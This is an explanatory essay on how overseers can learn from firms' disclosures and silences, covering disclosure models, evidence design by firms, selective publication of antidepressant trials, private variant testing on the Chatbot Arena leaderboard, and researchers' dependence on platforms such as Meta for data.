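Suppose a machine is worth $1,000 to a buyer if it works and nothing if it breaks. With a full warranty, the firm charges $1,000 and refunds it if the machine breaks, so buyers don't need to know how reliable the machine is. A firm whose machines break 1% of the time earns $990 on average, and one whose machines break 20% of the time earns $800. Now suppose a firm offers its machine for $900 with no warranty. Only a firm whose machines break more than 10% of the time would earn more this way, and such a machine is worth less than $900, so buyers should refuse. In the same way, an overseer who can't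 verify a safety claim may learn something from whether the firm will accept liability for accidents, as long as the firm could afford to pay.

### Firms that may have nothing to disclose

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would not affect their firm's future earnings. One answer is that outsiders may not know whether the managers have any such information. Suppose a firm has evidence of its quality with probability p. A firm without evidence must stay silent and cannot prove that it has none. A firm with unfavorable evidence can therefore stay silent too, and outsiders cannot tell the two apart.

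Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives the condition that determines how many firms hide. Firms with evidence disclose if their quality is above some threshold t. The silent firms are then a mixture. A share 1 − p of all firms have no evidence, and their average quality is 1/2. A share pt have evidence but hide it, and their average is t/2. The average quality of all silent firms is therefore

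((1 − p)/2 + pt²/2) / (1 − p + pt)

A firm with quality exactly t must get the same price whether it discloses or not, so this average has to equal t. Rearranging gives

pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0

and the positive solution is

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p))/p

| Chance that a firm has evidence (p) | Threshold (t) | Share of all firms that are silent | Share of silent firms that are hiding evidence |
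|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

Because quality is spread evenly, t is also the share of firms with evidence that hide it. Even a little doubt about whether a firm has evidence lets many firms profit from hiding it. If 90% of firms have evidence, almost a quarter of the firms in that group can profitably hide it.

Buyers pay silent firms exactly what those firms are worth as a group, but they cannot tell them apart. When p is 0.9, they pay 0.24 for every silent firm's product, although the firms hiding something average 0.12 and those with no evidence average 0.5. An overseer who wanted to correct the bad firms would not know which ones they were.

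A firm whose test showed a quality of 0.1 gets 0.1 if buyers know that it has a result. If buyers are unsure, it can stay silent and get 0.24 when they think there is a 90% chance that it has a result, or 0.41 when they think the chance is 50%. If it could convince them that it had never tested, it would get 0.5, the average quality. Any firm with a below-average result therefore gains by seeming not to have tested.

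Whether a firm gains by avoiding a test depends on whether buyers would know it had tested. A firm that tests in secret can publish a good result and hide a bad one. It gets t if its quality is below t and its true quality otherwise, an average of (1 + t²)/2. At p = 0.5 this is 0.59, while a firm that doesn't test gets 0.41. The gain from secret testing is (1 − t)²/2, which is at least 0.125 because t is at most 0.5. If a test costs less than that, every firm will test. Buyers can work this out, so p rises to 1 and unraveling resumes. Escudé (2023) finds a similar effect in a model where the firm learns in secret and has only a limited ability to misreport. The audience is as sceptical as possible and ends up learning everything the firm discovered.

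Testing is less worthwhile for a firm when others can see that it has tested. Once buyers know that a result exists, the firm can't hide a bad one by staying silent, so it receives a price equal to its product's true quality. That price averages 0.5, the same as for a firm that visibly has not tested, so on average the firm is worse off by the cost of the test. A firm that suspects its product is poor has even more reason not to test.

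Smith suggests Dye's model suits drug and biotechnology companies, whose trial results arrive at times outsiders can't predict. It suits earnings forecasts less well, because a firm almost certainly has some useful information about its own earnings.

### Some results but not others

Outsiders may also know that a firm has run tests but not how many. Milgrom considers an audience that has time for only some of the results, and finds that the firm will report its best ones. Suppose a firm reports four scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. A sceptical reader who knows the firm ran ten tests will conclude that the other six scores were at most 0.6. If every score up to 0.6 was equally likely, the expected average of those six is 0.3, and that of all ten is 0.48. A reader who believes there were only four tests will take the average to be 0.75. Outsiders therefore need to know how many tests a company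 ran to interpret a drug company's trials or an AI company's safety report.

If testing is expensive, a published success can be informative even when a firm is free to hide its failures. *The Whole Truth?* shows this in a model of drug testing. Suppose a useless drug passes a trial by luck 5% of the time, a good drug passes 80% of the time, and approval is worth $10 million. If a trial costs $1 million, the maker of the useless drug won't run one, because a 5% chance of approval is worth only $500,000. Any drug that passes is therefore a good one. If a trial costs $100,000, the maker of the useless drug can keep running trials until one succeeds, so a single success doesn't show whether the drug is good.

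### When disclosure is costly

A firm may also stay silent because disclosure is expensive. *Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 2001), a survey that includes Verrecchia's own 1983 model, argues that the most convincing example is disclosing information that competitors could use. Preparing and verifying evidence also costs money.

Let disclosure cost c. A firm at the threshold t gets t − c if it discloses. If it stays silent, it gets t/2, the average of the silent firms. These are equal when t = 2c. If disclosure costs 0.1, firms below 0.2 stay silent, and if it costs 0.5 or more, no firm discloses.

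Firms as a whole would be better off if they could all agree never to disclose. When disclosure costs 0.1, the 80% of firms that disclose each pay it, so firms end up with 0.42 on average instead of 0.5. They pay because buyers would otherwise group them with the worst firms.

Verrecchia notes that doubt about whether a firm has evidence works like a disclosure cost, since both make silence less incriminating. But an overseer has to deal with them differently. Smith gives examples in which managers plainly have the information, such as firms that black out parts of contracts they must file with the American securities regulator, or don't disclose how individual divisions are doing. Disclosure costs are the more likely reason for silence in these cases, and a regulator could reduce them with a standard form or a promise of confidentiality, but neither would help much if firms were pretending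 to have no results.

### When the best firms stay silent

Both models predict that firms which have evidence but stay silent are the bad ones. Real organisations don't always follow this pattern. In *Silence is Safest*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the finance professors Philip Bond and Yao Zeng describe research which found that top business schools are the least likely to publicise their rankings, while mid-ranked schools are the most likely. Other researchers found that restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings do not display them, while somewhat lower-rated ones do, to stand out from those below them.

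Bond and Zeng argue that a firm may stay silent because it does not know what its audience wants. High profits please an investor but may attract a tax authority, a regulator or a union. Suppose a firm's riskiness r lies between 0 and 10. One kind of investor would pay r for the firm and the other kind would pay 10 − r, and the firm is equally likely to meet either. A firm at either extreme that discloses its riskiness gets 10 or 0. If firms at both extremes stay silent, investors know only that a silent firm is at one extreme or the other. Both kinds of investor might then pay about 5, or perhaps 4 because they dislike the uncertainty. A cautious firm at either extreme will prefer a certain 4 to a gamble between 10 and 0, while a firm in the middle can disclose and get a certain 5.

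The business schools and restaurants may also stay silent because they have other ways to show their quality. A famous school may see no need to mention a ranking, and doing so might make it look insecure. In either case, an overseer who always took silence as a sign of poor quality would sometimes judge the best institutions to be among the worst.

Firms also volunteer bad news more often than the standard models can explain. Smith suggests that managers may want a reputation for openness, or may fear that investors will sue them for keeping quiet.

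### Audiences that trust silence too much

Unraveling also requires the audience to be suspicious enough. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested this in a laboratory at Harvard Business School with 324 people, most of them undergraduates. In each of 45 rounds, a computer matched the participants in anonymous pairs and gave one of them, the sender, a whole number from 1 to 5. Everyone knew that each number was equally likely. The sender could report the number or say nothing, but could not lie. The other person, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high.

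The theory predicts that senders will report every number above 1 and that receivers will guess 1 whenever they hear nothing. Senders actually reported more than 90% of 4s and 5s and more than 80% of 3s, but only 44.5% of 2s. They also reported 11% of 1s.

Senders were right to hide the 2s, because in the sessions without feedback, receivers who heard nothing guessed about 2.3 on average. The hidden numbers actually averaged about 1.8. Senders predicted these guesses accurately. Receivers thought that senders reported only about 27% of 2s, when the true figure was over 42%, so they expected more 2s among the hidden numbers than there were. Many people played both roles. Participants understood as senders that silence helped them, but as a group they did not apply this well enough when they were receivers.

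Some participants learned the true number after every round. The results for the last 15 rounds show how much this helped:

| Treatment | Average hidden number | Average guess after silence |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback, fixed roles | 1.59 | 2.18 |
| No feedback, changing roles | 1.67 | 2.09 |
| Feedback, changing roles | 1.46 | 1.50 |

With feedback, the receivers' error almost disappeared, and senders reported more of the low numbers. But in a follow-up task, raising the stakes tenfold did not significantly reduce receivers' losses. Receivers' guesses also did not improve after they saw how often senders in the session had reported each number.

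Only part of an audience has to be naive for firms to profit from silence. Return to the example with quality between 0 and 1, and suppose that a fraction n of buyers assume that silent firms are average, while the rest are properly sceptical. If the price is the average of what buyers expect, the threshold satisfies

t = n/2 + (1 − n)t/2

which gives t = n/(1 + n). If a quarter of buyers are naive, all firms below 0.2 stay silent.

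Professional overseers may be more suspicious than students, and buyers who compete with each other may also do better. Jin and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which buyers bid for goods of undisclosed quality and the results came close to unraveling. But a regulator who seldom learns what silent firms were hiding is in much the same position as the receivers who got no feedback.

Field evidence also shows that people trust silence too much. The economist Alan Mathios studied salad dressings before and after American law made nutrition labels compulsory in the 1990s. Low-fat dressings already carried labels, while most of the fattier ones did not. Once labels were compulsory, the fattiest dressings lost market share. If shoppers had already assumed the worst about dressings without labels, the new labels would not have put them off. Jin and colleagues describe similar evidence from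 the cinema. Studios tend to withhold their weaker films from critics before release, and filmgoers don't fully infer that these films are worse.

Jin and colleagues expect voluntary disclosure to work better when buyers quickly discover the truth for themselves, such as whether a cereal is crunchy. People rarely discover how much fat was in their salad dressing or how clean a restaurant's kitchen was.

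### A duty to disclose and a duty to test

A law that requires firms to publish what they know is a good remedy when firms have the evidence anyway and the public is too trusting. When firms can choose whether to gather evidence, such a law may leave the overseer knowing less. Verrecchia cites work by Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite on how a duty to report affects the incentive to gather evidence.

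Suppose a test costs 0.05 and firms know nothing about their quality until they run it. If disclosure is voluntary and buyers are sceptical, every firm will test, because secret testing is worth at least 0.125. Buyers then learn the quality of every firm. Now suppose a perfectly enforced law makes firms publish any result they have. Silence proves that a firm has not tested, so buyers pay it 0.5. A firm that tests can also expect 0.5 but has to pay for the test, so no firm tests and buyers learn nothing.

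This is an extreme case. If some firms had reason to expect good results, they would still test, and buyers might become suspicious of those that hadn't. But the problem remains wherever ignorance is a better defence than a bad result.

A duty to test solves this problem because firms can no longer choose ignorance. It also removes the doubt that lets firms hide bad results in Dye's model. If everybody knows that every firm has a result, a sceptical audience can treat silence as the worst result, even if no law requires firms to publish. A duty to test therefore does more than a duty to disclose when firms could easily avoid gathering evidence or plausibly deny having it. If the audience is too trusting to read silence this way, overseers need both duties.

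A regulator that grants permits can also make scepticism a rule by treating a missing test result as a failure. Then no one has to judge what a firm's silence means. But the rule will be too harsh on firms that can't run the test or would have to reveal a valuable secret to comply.

A duty to disclose is also hard to enforce, because the regulator has to show that the firm had the evidence. Dye (2013) assumes that firms under such a duty still weigh the benefits of hiding information against the damages and the chance of being caught. In the example with quality between 0 and 1, a firm is most tempted to hide evidence when every other firm obeys the law. Buyers then take silence as a sign that a firm has no evidence and pay 0.5, so the worst firm gains 0.5 by hiding its result. The expected penalty must be at least 0.5 to deter it. If the regulator catches one offender in ten, the fine must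 be at least 5, which is five times the price of the best product.

Smaller penalties help only a little. When half of firms have evidence, an expected penalty of 0.1 lowers the threshold from 0.41 to 0.32. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre found that sponsors reported results by the one-year legal deadline for only 41% of 4,209 clinical trials in the United States.

A public register of tests, which firms must sign before they know the results, makes both duties easier to enforce, and it can help even without a duty to publish. Dye shows in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* that the threshold for disclosure falls steadily as investors become more likely to know whether a firm has information. If a register raised p from 0.9 to 0.99 in the earlier example, 9% of firms with evidence would hide it, down from 24%. But making tests visible can also discourage firms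 from testing, so a register works best for tests that firms have to run anyway.

Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2021), in *Disclosing to informed traders*, find that compulsory disclosure can give managers more reason to volunteer other information when investors already have some knowledge of their own. Verrecchia also cites a model by Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty in which limiting how vague a firm may be can increase how much it communicates. A regulator could, for instance, require an exact figure instead of a statement that a product meets the standard. Even an exact figure from a compulsory test may reveal little if the firm can design the test.

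## Firms that design the evidence regulators see

A drug company can test a new medicine for six weeks or for two years. The six-week trial will miss any harm that takes longer to appear. If the company chooses the short trial, it limits what the regulator can learn, even if it runs the trial honestly and hands over every result. Economists use the term "information design" for choosing which tests or data will exist in order to influence a decision.

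### A test that doubles the approvals

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works out how much someone can gain by designing the evidence a decision-maker sees. In its example, a prosecutor chooses how to investigate a defendant and must report the full outcome to a judge. The same numbers apply to product approval.

Suppose 30% of products are safe, and neither the firm nor the regulator knows which ones. The regulator thinks approving an unsafe product is as bad as rejecting a safe one, so it approves any product that is at least 50% likely to be safe. Without evidence, it rejects every product, and with a perfect test it would approve 30 in every 100.

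The firm instead picks a test that all safe products and some unsafe ones pass. Of 100 products, the 30 safe ones pass, and so do 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. A product that passes is therefore 50% likely to be safe, and the regulator approves all 60 that pass.

The regulator knows what share of products are safe, how often the test lets unsafe ones through and why the firm chose that test, and it sees the true result every time, so it isn't being fooled. It still approves a product that passes, because the product is 50% likely to be safe and refusing it would be no better. The firm doesn't have to rely on this tie. If the test let through 29 unsafe products instead of 30, a product that passed would be 51% likely to be safe, and the regulator would prefer to approve it.

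The test is nevertheless worthless to the regulator. It could have rejected every product without testing and been right about the 70 unsafe ones. Using the firm's test, the regulator correctly approves the 30 safe products and correctly rejects 40 unsafe ones, so it is still right about only 70. A perfect test would have made it right about all 100.

The only constraint Bayes' rule puts on the firm is that the regulator's beliefs after the test must average out to its belief before it. Here the regulator ends up giving 60% of products a 50% chance of being safe and the other 40% no chance, which averages 30%. The firm does best when a pass raises the regulator's belief just enough for approval and a failure lowers it as far as possible, since the regulator would reject the failed products anyway. When a share p of products are safe and the regulator's bar is b, the firm can win approval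 for a share p/b of all products. If p is already above b, the firm does best to run no test.

A sceptical audience can punish a silent firm by assuming the worst, and a second instrument might expose a falsified reading. Neither would work against this firm, because it has published everything and its result is correct, so the regulator needs a different test.

### When to stop collecting data

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) shows that a firm can get the same result as a test that passes exactly three-sevenths of unsafe products just by choosing when to stop testing.

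In their model, a company pays for a trial whose results arrive gradually and in public, so everyone's belief that the product is safe rises and falls. The company profits from approval whether or not the product is safe. Suppose it can apply only once, and the regulator must then decide on the evidence so far. The company stops the trial as soon as the belief reaches 50%, because more data could only hurt its chances of approval. If the belief falls, the company continues in the hope of a recovery. When research is free and the company loses nothing by waiting, each product ends up either at 50% or almost certainly unsafe, and the regulator approves 60 in 100 as before. The outcome is the same if the company sees the data first, provided it can prove what it found and the regulator knows how long the research lasted.

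The regulator can respond by committing to a higher bar before the research starts. If research is free, the higher the bar the better. If it is expensive, a higher bar makes the company give up sooner on products that might still be safe. The table shows both cases for 100 products. The costly case uses Henry and Ottaviani's model without discounting, and sets the cost so that a company facing a 50% bar gives up once the belief that a product is safe falls to 10%.

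| Approval bar | Free research: approved (unsafe) | Free research: correct decisions | Costly research: approved (unsafe) | Costly research: correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 (30) | 70 | 50 (25) | 70 |
| 70% | 43 (13) | 87 | 25 (8) | 80 |
| 90% | 33 (3) | 97 | 0 | 70 |

When research is costly and the bar is 70%, the company gives up once the belief falls to about 17%, so it abandons 12 of the 30 safe products. When the bar is 90%, it never starts the research, so the regulator learns nothing. The best bar in this example is a little over 70%.

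A regulator that decides case by case tends to ask for too much evidence. Because it doesn't pay for the research, it usually wants a little more, and companies that expect this give up earlier. Henry and Ottaviani find that the regulator does better by announcing a standard somewhat below the one it would otherwise insist on, though still above the point where it is indifferent between approving and rejecting.

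They compare these arrangements to the history of American drug regulation. In the early twentieth century, companies could sell a drug whenever they liked and leave doctors and patients to judge it. A medicine containing a toxic solvent then killed about 106 people, and a 1938 law made companies submit safety data to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a drug. The FDA gradually gained the power to demand more evidence. After the thalidomide disaster, amendments in 1962 strengthened its control over trials, and it can now set its standard of evidence before research begins.

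Henry and Ottaviani find that letting the company, rather than the regulator, decide when to stop research can be best for society as a whole if research is expensive enough. Their measure of social benefit counts the company's costs and profits as well as the regulator's aims.

### Choosing which observations to report

A firm can also influence a study by selecting what goes into it. It might give a new treatment to the healthiest patients, or take ten measurements and report the highest. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2018) examined when this leaves the evaluator worse off than a random sample of the same size, and found that it sometimes leaves the evaluator better off.

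Suppose each measurement equals a product's true quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest of ten measurements is on average 1.54 too high. A regulator who knows this can subtract 1.54. The remaining error has a standard deviation of only 0.59, because the highest of ten normal draws varies less than a single draw does, so the regulator can estimate quality more precisely from the highest of ten measurements than from one taken at random.

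The result reverses when errors are exponential. Such errors are occasionally very large, and the highest of ten measurements is likely to contain one of these large errors. The standard deviation of that highest measurement is about 1.24, so selection hurts the regulator. When errors follow a Gumbel distribution, selection shifts them upward without changing the distribution's shape, so the regulator neither gains nor loses.

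Even in the favourable case, the regulator would learn more from the whole set. The average of all ten normal measurements has an error of 0.32. But Di Tillio and colleagues point out that a researcher who is allowed to select has more reason to collect data, so a regulator may sometimes prefer to allow selection.

If the regulator doesn't know how many measurements the firm took, it can't tell how much to subtract. This uncertainty tends to make selected evidence less useful, although Di Tillio and colleagues show that such evidence can still be better than a random sample.

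### Two records of the same antidepressant trials

Doctors who read medical journals used to have no easy way of knowing how many trials a company had run. The FDA knew, because companies must register with it every trial they intend to use to support an application. They must also specify in advance how they will collect and analyse the data. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) used the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 approved antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, to check what the journals had left out.

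| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

To someone reading the journals, 48 of 51 trials, or 94%, had succeeded. According to the FDA, 38 of 74 had, or 51%.

The drugs also looked stronger in print. Turner and colleagues found that the difference between drug and placebo was 0.31 standard deviations in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, which is 32% higher. For individual drugs, the exaggeration ranged from 11% to 69%. The drugs still beat placebo in the FDA's full data.

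Unpublished trials account for only part of this. In 11 trials, the drug failed on the main outcome the company had specified in advance, but the article presented a different, positive result as the main one, a switch that readers could not have detected from the article alone. Nine of the 11 articles left out the failed outcome altogether.

Turner and colleagues could not determine whether the trials went unpublished because companies did not submit them or because journals rejected them. Either way, a doctor choosing a drug would not find these trials in the journals.

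### What trial registration changed

A public registry gives outsiders some of the information the FDA already had. If a company must record each trial and its main outcome before the trial starts, readers can count the trials that were never published and notice when a paper reports a different main outcome from the one registered. Registration requirements began to take effect in 2005, and a 2007 US law required companies to report the results of certain trials.

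*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. Journal articles matched the FDA's verdict for all 15 positive trials and for 7 of the 15 others (47%). For the older drugs, they matched it for only about one in ten of the trials that weren't positive. Selective publication exaggerated the effect size by 0.05 for the newer drugs, half the 0.10 for the older ones.

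The improvement was uneven. Vilazodone's makers published both of its successful trials, but none of its five unsuccessful ones appeared in a journal. With so few drugs, one company's habits can change the average a lot. How much the law contributed is also hard to tell, since it took effect slowly. According to the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, it only came into force in practice for trials due to report after January 2018, and the FDA does not publicly track compliance.

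Enforcement is still patchy. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the FDA sent the letters to Duchesnay and Addex in October 2026. In Europe, *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (Bruckner, 2026) describes an academic study that found half of all trials of medicines were violating a new transparency law. In July 2026, the agency announced measures to improve reporting.

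### Private tests on an AI leaderboard

AI developers have had a similar chance to pick their best result. Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, lets people ask two anonymous AI models a question and vote for the better answer. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model, much like a chess rating.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers privately tested many variants on Chatbot Arena and made only their preferred one public. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 10 private variants from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models. Meta's total was 43 when they included a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. They saw no private tests by academic labs. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models on Chatbot Arena.

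Picking the best of many scores exaggerates quality even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose each variant has a true score of 1200, and the measured scores vary around it because each rests on a limited number of votes. The table shows the average of the highest score for two sizes of random error:

| Variants tested | Best score, standard deviation of 5 | Best score, standard deviation of 10 |
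|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1200 | 1200 |
| 2 | 1203 | 1206 |
| 10 | 1208 | 1215 |
| 27 | 1210 | 1220 |
| 50 | 1211 | 1222 |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disputed much of the paper in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It correctly noted that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error, but a developer who publishes the higher of two such scores is taking advantage of that error. LMArena estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, which agrees with the smaller error in the table. It added that the effect fades as people vote on the released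 model, because nobody selected the new votes for being favourable.

Singh and colleagues had simulated a much larger gain, about 50 points for 20 variants in one passage and about 100 points for 10 in another. LMArena objected in *Feedback on Figure 7* that this simulation mixed luck with real differences between variants, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. For example, if the variants' true scores had a standard deviation of 20 points and the measurement error had a standard deviation of 10, the highest scorer of 27 variants would score about 45 points above the average, with about 36 of those points coming from real differences and 9 from luck.

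LMArena therefore has the stronger argument about luck. But a "real" gain here means only that Arena's voters prefer the variant, and developers who can test dozens of variants can tailor a model to those voters, as Meta did with its entry. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences.

Singh and colleagues also called private testing an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena replied that it had published its rules in March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed.

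Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score, including those of private variants, and limiting how many variants a developer can test at once, for example to three. The operator, now called Arena, has adopted neither. Its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows several private variants and shares their results only with the developer. Arena does mark a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public release. If a developer launches a model on Arena before its general release, the two versions must be identical, or Arena removes the score. These rules address lucky scores and substituted models, but readers still can't see how many variants a developer tried.

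### Rules for evidence that firms design

The most direct remedy is for the regulator to choose the test, which doesn't have to be perfect. In the product example, if the test passed every safe product and only a tenth of the unsafe ones, the regulator would decide correctly 93 times in 100, up from 70 with the firm's test.

The firm may still have to carry out the test, but it has less reason to hurry once its product is on sale. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, found that many of the studies companies owe the FDA after approval are behind schedule or overdue. RAPS's *Study* summarises more encouraging research, which found that companies had completed the studies for nearly nine in ten drugs with required or promised studies, and had published most of the results. Both findings can be true because a late study can still be completed, but patients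 take the drug in the meantime.

A fixed test also lets firms design for the test, as Volkswagen's engineers did with the published driving schedule. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) propose that AI benchmarks be independently governed, with public procedures and a secret, changing set of questions. Developers could then check that the process was fair without being able to train on the questions.

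Advance registration is cheaper, and it works well against hidden selection. It should cover the number of studies, their main outcomes and the rule for ending them. A regulator who knows these can correct for a firm that reported only its best result or stopped a study when the results looked favorable. Registration cannot make a weak test more informative, however. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the regulator knew the whole design in advance and still learned nothing useful.

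When firms do design their own tests, the regulator can demand stronger evidence than it would from its own test, but the higher threshold is hard to maintain. A regulator that has announced a 70% threshold will eventually receive an application for a product that is 60% likely to be safe, and judged on its own, that product deserves approval. If the regulator approves it, other companies will also stop their research at 60%.

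## Platforms' control over researchers' data

Researchers can seldom run their own trials on a social media platform without the company's help, whereas a university can buy a drug that is on sale and test it independently. The software that selects what each user sees runs on the company's computers, which also store the record of what it selected. The company can therefore limit what outsiders learn about the platform without falsifying any data.

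### What only the platform holds

To know how a platform affects people, outsiders have to know what people saw on it. They can collect public posts and count their shares, but a post with 1,000 shares may have reached 10,000 people or a million, and only the platform records the views. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) points out that earlier researchers had to rely on what people remembered in surveys, or on data from Twitter, which only 23% of the public used.

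To tell what a ranking algorithm did, researchers need to see the posts it could have shown and didn't, as well as the posts it showed. A user's feed may be full of partisan posts because the algorithm ranked them above other posts, or because the user's friends post little else. Even a full record of what the user saw would not be enough to tell which.

Researchers also need experiments. People with extreme views seek out partisan content, so a link between the two doesn't prove that the content changed anyone's mind. Altering the feeds of randomly chosen users and comparing them with other users would show whether it did. Platforms do this all the time to test new features. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (Tucker and Allen, 2025) explains that outside researchers generally need the platform's collaboration to run such an experiment, and that this collaboration is rare.

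### Access that a company can withdraw

For years Twitter let academics download posts for free through an API, an interface that lets one program request data from another. Twitter, now X, ended this free access in 2023, as Boutopoulou (2026) describes in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*. The following year Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists had used to see which public posts were spreading. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open to approved academics and non-profit researchers but not to most newsrooms. Both companies had offered access voluntarily, so they were free to end it or choose who kept it.

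Facebook also acted against researchers who collected data without its help. The Ad Observatory, a project at New York University, asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the advertisements Facebook showed them and the reasons it gave for showing them. In October 2020 Facebook told the researchers to stop, and in August 2021 it disabled their accounts, which also cut off their access to its archive of political advertisements and to CrowdTangle.

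Facebook argued that the extension collected information about people who had not consented, and cited a privacy order from the US Federal Trade Commission. A commission official replied publicly that the order did not rule out exceptions for good-faith research. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and found that it did not collect users' personal posts or information about their friends.

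### A dataset with half the users missing

A company can also give researchers access to data that is wrong. In 2018 Facebook and a group of academics set up Social Science One to give outside researchers data on links shared on Facebook. The main dataset listed how many users had viewed, clicked on and shared each link. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, noticed that the dataset's figures did not match Facebook's own published report on its most widely viewed content. Facebook then admitted that the dataset left out about half of Facebook's American users, those who had not engaged with political pages enough for the company to estimate their political leaning. It apologised and blamed a technical error.

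Facebook had also added random noise to the figures so that nobody could identify individual users. The noise did less damage than the omission because researchers knew how much there was and could allow for it, whereas they didn't know that users were missing. Suppose that false stories made up 4% of the news that the included users saw and 1% of what the missing users saw, and that both groups saw equal amounts of news. The true figure would be 2.5%, but the dataset would show 4% however many links researchers examined.

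The error probably made Facebook look more partisan than it was, so it is unlikely to have been deliberate. Giglietto could detect it only because Facebook had published other figures without the same error.

### The 2020 election studies

The largest collaboration so far took place around the 2020 US presidential election. Meta employees and outside academics ran experiments on American users of Facebook and Instagram who had agreed to take part. In most of them, Meta changed the feeds of a randomly chosen group for three months, and the team surveyed those people and a control group about their political attitudes. Nyhan and colleagues report that the lead academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, took no money from Meta, and registered their analysis plan before any data were available, and that Meta could not block the publication of any result.

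The experiments changed people's feeds much more than their political views. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced the usual ranking with reverse chronological order. People then spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their polarisation and political knowledge did not change significantly. In a study of 23,377 Facebook users, Nyhan and colleagues reduced posts from politically like-minded sources to 36% of what some users saw, compared with 54% in the control group. They detected no change in any of the eight attitudes they measured.

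Another experiment removed posts that other users had reshared. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) quotes the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, who wrote that removing these posts reduced political knowledge but not polarisation.

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, paid people $150 to leave Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the election, and paid a control group $25 to leave for one week. The longer break reduced political participation, mainly online. Its effects on polarisation, turnout and belief in the election's legitimacy were close to zero. Leaving Facebook seems to have reduced people's knowledge of general news, and possibly their belief in false stories.

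The most recent paper, *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), reports an experiment that cut people's exposure to sources of repeated misinformation by about 70%. The reduction had no measurable effect on their beliefs or attitudes, even among people who had previously seen a lot of such content.

Some of the findings were unfavourable to Meta. AllSides' *Facebook opened its doors to researchers* (2023) summarises a study of 208 million American users, which found that liberals and conservatives saw very different political news and that conservatives encountered far more misinformation. *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* found that 49 networks of deceptive accounts reached at least 37 million Facebook users.

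The experiments are good evidence that changing one person's feed for a few months has little effect on that person's politics, but weaker evidence about the effect of the platform as a whole. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes that ranking may also influence what people choose to post, if they learn what the algorithm rewards. An experiment on a small share of users can't capture this, because everyone else keeps posting for the usual algorithm. The participants were also unusual, since Allcott and colleagues invited 10.6 million people to get 19,857 for the Facebook part of their experiment.

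### "Independence by permission"

Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed Meta's research partnership on the 2020 US election for more than 500 hours. In an interview, *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023), he discussed his conclusion that the research was rigorous and trustworthy but should not be a model for future work, because it was "independence by permission".

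The academics never had the raw data on their own computers, although they could check the code and watch Meta's staff run analyses on a shared screen. Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds, and it also turned down proposals to create new kinds of feed. The academics could therefore test the effect of removing or demoting something, but not whether a differently designed algorithm would make people less polarised.

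The researchers also relied on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed. One team asked for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta refused. After the journal had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that the team could have used a different kind of network data, which another team had. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information. Wagner could not tell whether Meta's staff had withheld this information or whether there had been a misunderstanding.

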